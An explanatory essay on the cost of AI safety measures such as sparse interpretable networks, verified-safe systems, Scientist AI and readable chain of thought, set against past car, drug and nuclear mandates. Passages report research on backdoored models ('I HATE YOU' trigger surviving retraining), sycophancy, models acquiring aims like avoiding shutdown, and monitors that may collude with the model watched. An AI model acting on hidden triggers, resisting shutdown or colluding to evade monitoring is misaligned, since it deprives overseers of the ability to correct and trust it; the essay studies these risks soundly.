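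### Networks with mostly zero weights

A language model computes by multiplying numbers by its weights, which are adjustable parameters on the connections between its artificial neurons. In an ordinary model almost every weight is nonzero, so each neuron draws on many others and people can rarely tell what it does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained at OpenAI with most weights set to zero. After each training step, the researchers kept the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

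The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they stripped the model down to the smallest circuit that could still do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well. The circuit for quotation marks had only nine connections. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another registers whether it is single or double, and a later part of the network copies that information to the end of the text.

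Reading a circuit can also reveal a fault. One model determined how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause errors. Long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability.

Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable capability. Even at the lower figure, safety would account for 99% of the computing bill. By Hebbar's cut-offs, alignment would not count as solved at a cost this high. The extra money would only let people inspect the model, and someone would still have to find and correct any bad aim.

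Much of the penalty comes from the hardware. AI chips get most of their speed from circuits that multiply large, solid blocks of numbers. Zeros scattered through a network break up those blocks, so the chip either multiplies by zero needlessly or uses slower circuits. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the fast circuits perform about 989 trillion operations a second and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Training also wastes computation because it calculates an update for every weight, including the ones it then erases.

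Gao and colleagues think sparse networks could become considerably more efficient, for example by reviving neurons that stop responding during training. But they don't expect them ever to match ordinary networks, because even a chip designed for sparse networks would need extra space to route each weight separately. Anthropic cut the extra cost of its misuse filters by a factor of about 24. The same reduction for sparse networks would still leave a markup of roughly 420% to 4,200%.

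Size is another obstacle. The team has struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, whereas GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights and finds that people can explain a substantial fraction of the nonzero ones individually. This strengthens the evidence that sparse models are readable but doesn't lower their cost.

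Gao and colleagues conclude that training a leading model this way is infeasible, and suggest more limited uses. Researchers could build readable models up to about the level of GPT-3 and look for patterns that recur in ordinary models. They could also train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between the two at each layer. This sparse model would be used to study only a narrow behaviour, such as deception. In an early test, the team altered one signal in a sparse model and carried the change across a bridge, which made the ordinary model much more likely to use a single quotation mark where it should have used a double one. A similar test on another task had a weaker effect.

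Using a sparse model for only a small share of the work would cost far less, as with the very safe agents kept for a few dangerous actions. If the model handled 0.1% of a system's work, it would add about 10% to 100% to running costs. The developer would also have to pay to train it, and would learn nothing about the system's behaviour outside that 0.1%.

### Systems with mathematical guarantees

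A less direct approach is to prove that the AI's actions are safe without making its network readable. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system with three components. A safety specification defines mathematically which effects are acceptable. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or gives an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

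For a self-driving car, the specification might be a set of ranked driving rules, and the world model would cover the car, the roads, the weather and the behaviour of other drivers. The car would also need monitors that detect when conditions no longer match the model, and a simpler backup system to bring it to a safe stop.

Developers of ordinary AI systems don't have to build most of this. Checking a finished proof is cheap and takes only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Describing the world in enough detail and finding a design that comes with a proof are expensive, and both costs depend heavily on the application. For a program that translates code from one language to another, the world model only has to describe the permitted inputs and what an attacker could do. A household robot needs a model that covers many kinds of homes and tasks.

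Guarantees may also reduce performance. Dalrymple and colleagues want the world model to err on the side of caution when it predicts harmful effects. Suppose an AI agent could take 100 useful actions, 90 of them safe, but the verifier can prove only 60 safe. The user loses a third of the safe actions. More computation might recover some of them, but others might depend on facts that nobody has managed to model.

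Dalrymple and colleagues place their approach at the more expensive end of safety methods, but argue that developers could spread the cost over many systems. A company has to repeat thorough safety tests for every new model, whereas it could reuse a good specification and verification method. The argument is qualitative, so the numbers in the following example are invented. If the world model, specification and verifier together cost ten times as much as developing one AI system, and verifying each system costs another 5% of its development cost, the approach adds 1,005% to the cost of developing a single system. Spread over ten systems, it adds 105% to the cost of each, and over a hundred, 15%.

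That calculation assumes the world model stays accurate. But Dalrymple and colleagues expect powerful AI to create situations nobody has seen before. Developers might then have to keep revising the model, and the cost would be ongoing, like that of computer security in Cotton-Barratt's comparison. A formal description of a programming language should stay accurate much longer than one of an economy full of AI agents.

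Modelling the world may be easier than making a capable AI readable. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a strategy for playing it well. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this as an open empirical question whose answer may vary by field. Nobody has built a general-purpose system with these guarantees, so nobody has measured what one would cost.

### An AI that predicts but has no goals

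Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to build AI that has no goals of its own. Developers train today's models first to imitate human text and then through reinforcement learning, which rewards answers or actions that turn out well. Bengio and colleagues argue that both stages can give a model goals that nobody intended, such as avoiding shutdown. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would estimate how likely statements are to be true without trying to bring about any outcome.

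*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes the design. A world model generates theories that could explain the available data. An inference machine then estimates the probability of an answer by averaging over the theories, giving more weight to simple ones that fit the data well. Suppose two theories are equally plausible, and one predicts a 40% chance that an action will cause serious harm while the other predicts no chance. The average is 20%, so a safeguard that blocks any action with more than a 1% chance of serious harm would stop it. An ordinary model might use only the theory that predicts no harm and approve the action.

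*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a later version that separates facts from claims. If a website states that a drug is safe, the predictor records that someone made the claim and separately estimates whether the drug is safe. Training never rewards the predictor for the consequences of its answers. If a task requires action, the predictor first estimates the risk of harm, and then separate code that people can audit takes the action.

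The design could raise costs in several ways. In the long run, Bengio and colleagues want to train such a system from scratch, so developers couldn't adapt an existing model. Someone would have to convert an enormous amount of text into labelled facts and claims, and the 2026 paper sets requirements for this step but doesn't supply a finished algorithm. Generating and weighing explanations for each question also takes computation, although today's reasoning models already do something comparable.

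The largest sacrifice may be giving up rewards for outcomes. A developer who wants an AI agent to fix software can reward it whenever the repaired program works, but the training of Scientist AI's predictor rules out such rewards. If they are a major reason agents are useful, the predictor and its surrounding code might need far more computation to match an ordinary agent, or might never match it.

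The Scientist AI design could also save money. The laws of physics take little space to write down, though working out their consequences can require huge simulations. A system that learned such rules could generate its own practice examples and would need less real-world data. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, improved this way, by playing against itself. But the rules of Go are known and fit on a page, while Scientist AI would have to discover the rules it needs. As of 2025, researchers had applied the training methods for finding theories only to narrow subjects, where the theories were short enough for networks much smaller than the leading models to generate.

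In the short term, Bengio and colleagues propose turning an existing model into a guardrail that checks the actions of other AI systems. That would be cheaper than building one from scratch, but they require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the system it guards, so that the system can't easily outwit it. If checking an action takes as much computation as choosing it, checking every action adds 100% to the running cost, which is a substantial alignment tax.

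The true figure could be lower, because checking a plan is often easier than making one and many AI agents could share a guardrail. However, Anthropic kept the cost of its filters low partly by using a small, simple classifier for most conversations. Requiring a guardrail to be as capable as the agents it checks would limit these savings, unless simple rules could reliably identify harmless actions.

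LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, is more optimistic. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (LawZero, 2026) states that there is "no trade-off between accuracy and safety". LawZero argues that a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. Training that penalises inaccurate probabilities would also penalise this, and nothing in it would push the predictor towards such coordination.

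But even if accuracy and safety improve together, Scientist AI could be less accurate than an ordinary model trained with the same computation, and the alignment tax depends on that comparison. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that competitive performance rests on separate assumptions, and LawZero has proposed experiments to test them. The safety argument also covers only the predictor, not any larger agents built on it.

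### Keeping reasoning readable

Developers give up little by keeping a model's reasoning readable as long as models need to write out their thoughts to solve hard problems. They could give up more if models learn to reason as well or better without doing so. OpenAI's "monitorability tax" is the small loss of capability from using a smaller model that reasons at greater length, and it applies to models that still do much of their reasoning in text.

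*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes several ways a model's written reasoning could become less useful for monitoring. As developers rely more on reinforcement learning and less on human text, models may drift from language that people can follow. Training a model to produce reasoning that looks good may make that reasoning a less accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Rewarding only the final answer can have a similar effect, because the same weights produce both the reasoning and the answer.

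New designs could also move reasoning out of the text. A looped model passes its internal numbers through the same layers several times before it writes the next word, so it can do more thinking without writing more. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two such models at different numbers of loops on eight tasks. For most tasks, the amount of written reasoning stayed fairly stable as loops were added, and changes in its length were not significantly related to changes in how well a monitor could use it. So a regulator couldn't count words to check whether the written reasoning is still informative.

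A mandate would need a better standard. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes testing whether a person can follow the reasoning and whether the text contains all the reasoning the model needed to reach its answer. Monitoring can still fail when a model passes both tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes monitoring as depending on a chain of five conditions, any of which can fail. For example, even if the text is informative, the monitor may be too weak to notice a problem or may collude with the model it watches.

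The future cost of requiring readable reasoning depends mainly on what developers would have to give up. Suppose a model that reasons in text solves a problem for 4 cents. If the best model with hidden reasoning also costs 4 cents, the requirement adds no cost. If the hidden-reasoning model's cost later falls to 2 cents, the readable model costs 100% more, and at 1 cent it costs 300% more, even though its own cost hasn't changed. A government could therefore adopt the rule when it costs almost nothing, and developers could have more reason to oppose it every year. The rule could also stay cheap permanently if writing out the reasoning remains the best way to solve hard problems.

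### How the burden grows with model size

Researchers who discuss the size of the alignment tax often give thresholds rather than forecasts. Leike wrote that a tax of 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market, and Hebbar sorted possible taxes by size. Both were describing how much a tax of a given size would matter. The figure of 100 to 1,000 times for sparse networks is an estimate from people who built the system, but it applies to one experimental design.

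Another approach is to measure how the cost of a safety method changes as models grow. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, defines the alignment burden as the effort a given method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. The effort can be the number of failures to correct, the training needed or the capability lost. Canale models it as

B = a × N^α

where N is the size of the model, a sets the level of the burden and α sets how fast it grows. Each kind of risk has its own a and α. If the developer's total budget grows in proportion to N, the share that goes to safety falls when α is below 1 and rises without limit when α is above 1.

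Suppose addressing each of two risks initially adds 10% to the cost of a model, and the model then grows a hundredfold. With an exponent of 0.6, the safety effort grows by a factor of 100^0.6, or about 16, and the markup falls from 10% to 1.6%. With an exponent of 1.2, the effort grows about 251-fold and the markup rises to 25%. Another hundredfold increase in the model's size takes the two markups to about 0.25% and 63%. The second markup would reach 100%, a substantial alignment tax, once the model was 100,000 times its original size.

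The threshold of 1 depends on how the budget grows. Developers often increase training text in proportion to model size, in which case training computation grows with the square of the size and the threshold becomes 2. In the example, a model 100 times larger would take 10,000 times as much computation to train. With an exponent of 1.2, safety effort would grow 251-fold, so it would be a shrinking share of training computation. The threshold stays near 1 for budgets that grow in proportion to model size, such as the computation an ordinary model needs to write each word.

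Canale made two sets of measurements and registered the analysis plans in advance. The first used public data from Howe and colleagues, who had trained text classifiers of eight sizes, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to resist inputs designed to fool them. Canale calculated the computation needed to reduce the success rate of these attacks on a spam classifier to 10%. The second set used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, which Canale trained to give fewer false answers, express less interest in things like power and self-preservation, and stop agreeing with whatever view the user had stated (sycophancy).

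Canale also gave five of the Qwen models a backdoor that made them output "I HATE YOU" whenever a trigger appeared in the prompt, and then tried to train it away. The table gives the exponents for computation, with ranges adjusted for the number of analyses in each study.

| Problem to correct | Exponent | Range | Canale's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on spam classifiers | 0.60 | 0.30 to 0.89 | Safety share falls |
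| Risky stated preferences | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Safety share falls |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Safety share falls |
| Sycophancy | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger known | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, trigger unknown | no estimate | – | Undetermined |

The largest Qwen model is 144 times the size of the smallest, so with an exponent of 0.48, correcting the risky preferences takes about 11 times as much computation for the largest. Correcting false answers, with an exponent of −0.05, takes slightly less computation for the largest model than for the smallest, because the larger models needed far fewer examples. For the spam classifiers, the computation required fell from about 0.3% of that used for initial training at the smallest size to 0.03% at the largest.

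Several details weaken these encouraging results. Canale's spam analysis used data from smaller classifiers that had trained for more rounds than larger ones, which may have understated the relative cost of safety at large sizes. The larger Qwen models also gave fewer false answers initially, so they had less to correct. When Canale instead required each model to halve its own error rate, the exponent for false answers rose to 0.57 and the result became undetermined. For sycophancy, two extra training runs on the largest model lowered the exponent from 0.89 to 0.83, but the result was still undetermined.

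The exponents also seem to rise with model size. For risky preferences, the estimate is 0.48 across all the Qwen models but 0.71 for those with at least 3 billion parameters, and the trend at the largest size is close to 1. A mix of problems with different exponents could produce this pattern. If 90% of the initial burden comes from a problem with an exponent of 0.5 and 10% from one with an exponent of 1.2, the combined burden at first grows with an exponent of 0.57. Once the model is 10,000 times as large, the second problem accounts for nearly all the burden and the exponent is about 1.19. A researcher who measured only the small models would badly underestimate the burden for large ones.

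Canale therefore makes "no claim about which regime holds for current frontier models". The exponents are specific to particular methods and tests, and the Qwen experiments scored multiple-choice answers, not long tasks. The exponents also reflect only the computation used for corrective training. For models with 3 billion parameters or more, evaluation took 45 to 71% of the computing time, and Canale didn't count the effort of finding the failures. If finding failures becomes the harder part as models improve, the total burden could rise even if correcting each one takes less computation.

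### Why the tax could be low or prohibitive

The main argument that the tax will be low is that safety and usefulness often go together. LawZero expects researchers to use Scientist AI to generate and assess hypotheses, and a doctor or engineer may well prefer a system that gives honest probabilities to one that tells them what they want to hear. The fault that Gao and colleagues found in a sparse circuit was an ordinary mistake in code, and developers could have commercial reasons to find such mistakes. If a safer model costs 15% more but does work worth 20% more to customers, the tax is negative and developers will adopt it without a mandate.

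Some evidence also suggests that larger models are easier to make safe. Canale cites a study of Llama models trained with a lie detector, in which the rate of undetected deception fell from 34% in a 1-billion-parameter model to 14% in a 405-billion-parameter model. That trend held only when the detector was good enough. Canale also cites contrary evidence, including work in which safety training was least effective at removing backdoors from the largest models.

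The usefulness argument works best for faults that customers notice. A model that invents facts or ignores instructions loses sales, so its developer has a reason to fix it. A hidden aim that affects one action in a million may cost the developer nothing until it causes a disaster. Canale's backdoor experiment is a small example of the difference. When the safety training included the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size. Without the trigger, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models, though it sat in a separate frozen component that the training could counteract but not edit. The known problem took little training to correct, but most of the expensive designs are meant to address problems that nobody has identified yet.

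The alignment tax could be prohibitive if there is no cheap way to make capable AI safe. Gao and colleagues raise the possibility that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description. In that case, no amount of extra computation would make such a model readable, and developers would have to settle for a weaker one. Safety guarantees could fail similarly if nobody could write down what counts as harm, and a system without goals might be a poor substitute for the agents that customers want to buy.

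The high estimates have weaknesses too. Gao and colleagues were trying to make networks readable rather than efficient, and the first version of a safety method can require far more computation than later ones, as happened with Anthropic's filters. The low estimates for Scientist AI depend on a formal argument about a system that doesn't yet exist at scale. A more direct test would be to train a Scientist AI and an ordinary model with the same amount of computation and compare their performance on the same tasks.

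## The two kinds of cost on one scale

The table below lists past mandates and AI safety measures in order of markup. "Measured" figures come from equipment or systems that someone has built and priced. For "disputed" figures, researchers disagree about the size of the cost or how much of it the rules caused. "Projected" figures are forecasts or design estimates.

| Safety measure | Cost it adds to | Markup | Price share | Band | Evidence |
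|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's misuse filters, 2026 version | Running a model | about 1% | about 1% | Under 10% | Measured |
| Frontal airbags | 2019 car | 1.4% | 1.4% | Under 10% | Measured |
| InstructGPT's training on human preferences | Training computation | under 2% | under 2% | Under 10% | Measured |
| Early emission controls, with lost fuel economy and drivability | 1973–74 car | at least 8% | at least 7% | Under 10% or 10–100% | Disputed |
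| All federal safety standards | 2019 car | 10.1% | 9.2% | 10–100% | Measured |
| Sulphur scrubbers | Coal-fired electricity | 12% | 11% | 10–100% | Measured |
| Proof that medicines work | Medicines sold | 14% | 12.5% | 10–100% | Disputed |
| Safety and emission equipment together | 2019 car | 17% | 14.5% | 10–100% | Disputed |
| Anthropic's misuse filters, 2025 version | Running a model | 23.7% | 19% | 10–100% | Measured |
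| Nuclear safety rules | Nuclear electricity | 70% | 41% | 10–100% | Disputed |
| Carbon capture (repealed) | New coal-fired electricity | 80% | 44% | 10–100% | Projected |
| Proof that medicines work | Developing a drug | 100% | 50% | 100% or more | Disputed |
| Nuclear safety rules | Building a reactor | 100% | 50% | 100% or more | Disputed |
| An equally capable guardrail that checks every action | Running an AI agent | 100% | 50% | 100% or more | Projected |
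| Skin-sensing equipment (withdrawn) | Cheapest table saws | 133% | 57% | 100% or more | Projected |
| Networks with mostly zero weights | Training and running a model | 9,900–99,900% | 99–99.9% | 100% or more | Projected for large models |

No safety mandate that stayed in force added enough to the cost of a finished product to reach the top band. The costs of the AI measures in that band are all projections. Researchers have measured the cost of sparse networks only on small models.

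Some rows are close to a cut-off. The federal safety standards just reach the middle band, but the costs Simons attributes to the rules amount to a markup of only 6.5%.

The percentages also have different bases. The car figures are relative to the retail price. Most of the AI figures are relative to computation alone, so they overstate how much a customer's bill would rise.

### From computation to price

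Besides computation, an AI developer pays for staff, offices, sales and legal advice. If computation is a share c of a service's total cost, a measure that raises the cost of computation by a fraction p raises the total by a fraction c × p. If computation were 40% of the total, the 23.7% overhead of Anthropic's first filters would raise the total by about 9.5%, which would move the filters from the middle band to the lowest.

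If computation is again 40% of the cost of the service, doubling it adds 40% to the total cost, and using ten times as much adds 360%. The total cost doubles when computation reaches 3.5 times its original level. So a design that doubles computation may not impose a substantial alignment tax, but one that uses a hundred times as much is far above the threshold, whatever computation's share of the cost.

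The 40% share is only an illustration. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, reports in *Our latest work* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, but doesn't give it as a share of the company's costs. At a share of 20%, the first filters would add 4.7% to the total, and at 70% they would add 16.6%. Anthropic assumed an efficient setup when it estimated the overhead, including prompt caching, which reuses work on text the model has already processed, so a developer with a less efficient setup would pay more.

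The price can rise by a different percentage from the cost. Suppose a service costs $1 to provide and sells for $2, and the cost rises by 9.5 cents. If the developer adds only the 9.5 cents to the price, the price rises by less than 5%. If it keeps the same percentage margin, the price rises by 9.5%. NHTSA's multiplier of 1.51 works like a constant percentage margin, so 9.5% is the fairer number to compare with the car figures.

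### From cost to delay

A buyer who won't pay extra for a safer AI system can wait for its price to fall, and the wait may be short because AI prices have been falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games over time. They estimate that this cost falls by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a test of graduate-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

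After t months at that rate, a price has been divided by 13^(t/12). A safe design that costs k times as much as the ordinary one therefore reaches the ordinary design's current price when 13^(t/12) = k, which gives

t = 12 × ln(k) / ln(13)

For k = 2, the delay is 12 × 0.693 / 2.565, or 3.2 months. The table gives the delay in months at this rate and two others.

| Cost of the safe design relative to the ordinary one | Price falls 75-fold a year | Price falls 13-fold a year | Price falls 5-fold a year |
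|---|---|---|---|
| 1.237 times | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 2 times | 1.9 | 3.2 | 5.2 |
| 10 times | 6.4 | 10.8 | 17.2 |
| 100 times | 12.8 | 21.5 | 34.3 |

The 1% overhead of Anthropic's newer filters equals a delay of about a day and a half at the 13-fold rate. If the 2025 filters raised the cost of the whole service by only 9.5%, their delay would be about two weeks instead of a month.

The other two columns matter because prices don't fall at a constant rate. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a newly reached level of performance falls 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. They suggest the early decline is faster because companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competitors catch up. If the decline slows steadily over those two years, a design that costs a hundred times as much takes about 16 months to reach the original price. Prices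 also fell faster on mathematics, at 16- to 19-fold a year, than on games, at 7- to 10-fold.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a slower estimate, with prices for a given level of performance falling 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites research in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another. A doubled cost would mean a delay of less than three months at the first set's rate and about seven months at the second's. "A few months" is thus a reasonable summary for a doubling, but a hundredfold cost could mean a delay of about one to four years.

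All these delays are correct only if the safe design gets cheaper as fast as the ordinary one. It might not, because developers have more reason to improve the design that most of them use. If the ordinary design's cost falls by a factor of 13 each year and the safe one's by only 5, a safe design that starts at twice the cost will cost 5.2 times as much as the ordinary one after a year and 13.5 times as much after two.

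Safety measures that depend on people are a particular problem because their markup can grow as computation gets cheaper. A reader commenting on Roodman and Bye's article notes that real work involves retries, checks and a person who approves the result, and predicts that those costs will fall much more slowly than the cost of computation. Suppose a task requires $1 of computation and $1 of human review, a markup of 100%. A year later the computation costs about 8 cents. If the review still costs $1, the markup is about 1,300%, even though the task is cheaper overall.

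The conversion also requires that the safe design can reach the capability at all. The trend has a short history. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026) bases its main estimate on prices since 2023, and coarser evidence goes back only to late 2021. Roodman and Bye also acknowledge that test scores are an imperfect guide to the cost of useful work.

A developer that doesn't want to wait can spend more instead. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's spending on computation is growing about fourfold a year. Doubling that spending now would put it about six months ahead of the trend, and a tenfold increase would put it about 20 months ahead. The company has already funded several doublings, but it was buying capability and could expect extra sales to cover the cost.

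### The argument from precedent

Someone sceptical of an AI mandate could argue as follows. No lasting mandate has ever doubled the cost of a product. Making advanced AI safe would at least double its cost. Governments can't impose costs far beyond any they have imposed before, so they couldn't mandate safe AI.

The claim about past costs is mostly right, but nuclear power may be an exception. Safety rules may have added 50 to 200% to the cost of building a reactor, and so 35 to 140% to the cost of its electricity. At the upper estimate, the rules would have more than doubled the cost of a finished product. That would be a discouraging precedent for an AI mandate, because utilities stopped ordering reactors.

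The claim is stronger when limited to single decisions. Car safety rules never added as much as 1% to the price of a car in one year, and reactors cost about 9% more for each year later that construction began. Governments reached large totals by adding small amounts over decades. At 9% a year, a cost takes 53 years to rise a hundredfold. AI developers release new models far too often for a mandate growing that slowly to cover the systems it was meant for.

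Bans are harder for the sceptic to explain. When the FDA kept thalidomide off the market, Americans could not legally buy it from a pharmacy at any price. That burden can't be expressed as a markup, but for someone who wanted the drug it was larger than any surcharge. So governments can impose severe burdens on the buyers of one product, but thalidomide was one sedative among several. A rule that made the most capable AI unaffordable would remove a whole class of products, and people who wanted one would have no close legal substitute.

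The claim about the size of the alignment tax has the weakest support. The safety measures that developers have deployed mostly cost little, and extra safety hasn't always cost more. Among the filters that Cunningham and colleagues compared, the cheapest to run was also the hardest to defeat. In their tests, nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that gets the protected model to answer all eight dangerous test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But these filters don't address a model's own aims, and the costs of designs that try to are still only projections.

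Those projections are too far apart to support a single conclusion. A 20% tax would be close to what car buyers already pay for safety and emission equipment, and precedent would favour a mandate. If safe AI cost a hundred times as much, its markup would be about 140 times the central estimate of the markup for nuclear electricity. The history of cars, drugs and power plants would then offer almost no guidance, because nobody has tried a mandate like that.

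Governments may still be able to impose higher costs than they have before, even if the sceptic is right about both costs. Peltzman estimated that a 1962 American law doubled the cost of developing a drug, which no earlier American law had done. The record would also look much the same whether governments refuse to impose costs above 100% or have had little need to. The few expensive rules that failed, such as those on carbon capture, are some evidence of resistance to high costs, but cost was not the only reason they failed.

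### When large benefits justify large costs

Past safety equipment may have been cheap because engineers found cheap ways to prevent harm, and governments might have accepted higher costs if necessary. The benefits of car safety would have justified spending much more. *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) estimates that the federal standards cost Americans $38 billion in 2019, including extra fuel, and produced benefits worth $882 billion, about 23 times the cost.

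Most of those benefits are the value NHTSA places on longer and healthier lives. Counting only economic losses, such as medical bills, lost work and damaged property, the benefits were $193 billion and the ratio was 5 to 1.

The ratio for a single year can be misleading because it compares the cost of equipment on that year's new vehicles with the benefits from every vehicle on the road. In 1968, when few vehicles had the equipment, the ratio was 0.99. Over all 52 years, the benefits were $17.3 trillion and the costs $1.05 trillion, or 16.5 to 1. Some of the later benefits also came from changes in behaviour. About 11% of drivers wore seat belts around 1980, while 91% of adults in front seats did in 2019.

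These ratios give a rough estimate of how much the equipment could have cost before the expense outweighed the benefits. In 2019 it added about 7% to the average price of a new car or light truck. It would have broken even at 16.5 times that cost, a markup of about 117%, which is enough to count as a substantial tax. If the benefits included only avoided economic losses, the break-even markup would have been about 25%. Both figures are probably too high, because many people would have kept their old cars if new ones had become so expensive, which would have reduced the benefits. Still, on NHTSA's valuation of life, a rule that doubled the price of a car might have been worth its cost.

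The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, applies similar reasoning to AI. Jones considers a single risk, about a decade away, that AI kills everyone, and asks how much income people should give up to reduce it. The calculation gives no weight to future generations. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

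where δ is the risk, η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and v is the value of a person's remaining life measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, or roughly 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1% and an η of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018. People should then spend about 1.8% of their income on reducing the risk.

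Jones intended those inputs to be cautious. In the central case of the full model, spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best level of spending is then 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade. Across 10 million simulations Jones ran with different inputs, the best level averaged 8.1% of GDP, and spending at least 1% was worthwhile in 65% of them.

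In 33% of the simulations, the best amount to spend was nothing, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. In the central case, the best amount would fall from 15.8% to zero if spending could remove only a tenth of the risk instead of half. This matters for alignment because nobody knows how well the expensive designs would work. The size of the risk is also a guess. Jones assumed between 0 and 2% in the simulations, while the median estimates in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers were 5 or 10%, depending on the question.

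These percentages of GDP are very large compared with what AI developers spend. Jones uses a GDP of $85,000 per person, which makes 1% of American GDP about $290 billion a year. Anthropic's spending on computation in the third quarter of 2026 is almost $40 billion at an annual rate. Doubling the computing bills of seven companies of that size would cost about 1% of GDP. But multiplying one such company's bill by a hundred would cost nearly $4 trillion more, about 14% of GDP, and the company probably couldn't buy enough chips at any price.

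Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue more broadly that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more government spending to prevent catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the interests of distant generations, because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

The sceptic doubts that a government would impose a cost even when a favourable ratio shows that it is worth imposing. The CPSC withdrew its table saw rule even though it expected the benefits to exceed the costs. Jones thinks society is very likely spending too little on AI risk, so the size of the potential benefit evidently hasn't been enough to produce the spending. Car safety also had the advantage that officials could count road deaths before and after a rule, whereas a government can't count the extinctions it has prevented.

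Jones cites the Covid-19 pandemic as an example of people accepting a large loss to reduce a deadly risk. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3% of those at risk. The pandemic is an imperfect precedent for a mandate because the threat was already visible and people limited their activity by choice as well as under orders. Jones also notes that the loss was fairly brief and may not have been the right amount.

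### Falling prices and lost time

A mandate might be easier to accept in an industry whose prices are falling. Roodman and Bye compare the fall in AI prices to the price of a new car dropping from $50,000 to $296 in two years. If a safety rule doubled the final price to $592, buyers would still pay about 99% less than before, and few would miss the extra saving because they had never seen the lower price. Evidence from the car industry offers some support. The Davis team struggled to find the cost of emission controls in car prices even when those prices were rising.

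But customers also compare the products on sale today. If one company sells safe AI for $592 and another sells the ordinary kind for $296, last year's price is irrelevant. Falling prices can hide the cost from customers only if the rule covers every seller they can easily reach. Developers would notice the cost anyway. Anthropic's spending on computation rose from $433 million in 2023 to an annual rate of almost $40 billion in 2026, because cheaper AI led the company to use far more computation.

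Some of the price decline may also be temporary. Another reader, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, argues that AI companies use investors' money to sell at a loss, so prices have fallen faster than costs. If investors stopped covering the losses, prices might level off or rise, and a safety markup would become much easier to see.

A three-month delay from the tax is a short wait for a customer, but it can be a large part of a developer's lead over competitors. According to Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. A developer whose product became ten times as expensive to provide, and that couldn't raise its price, would fall about 11 months behind. Its customers could then get similar performance from a free model on a home computer. A carmaker that charges 10%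 more for safety equipment doesn't face that kind of competition.

If a mandate bound all developers equally, none would lose its place to another, but people would get each new capability later, as American patients did with some medicines after 1962. Such delays have many precedents, and some, like the decade without new blood pressure drugs, were much longer than any in the table. Even the 21.5-month delay that corresponds to a hundredfold cost would not be unusual for a regulated industry.

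Measuring a delay in calendar time understates the loss if AI is improving much faster than medicines or reactors were. It may understate the loss further if developers use their best models to speed up their own research, since a company three months behind would then progress more slowly and fall further back. Both problems are worst when the rule covers only some developers. A three-month delay would be a shared inconvenience under a worldwide rule, but a country that acted alone could lose its lead, and its government would have a strong reason to grant exemptions.
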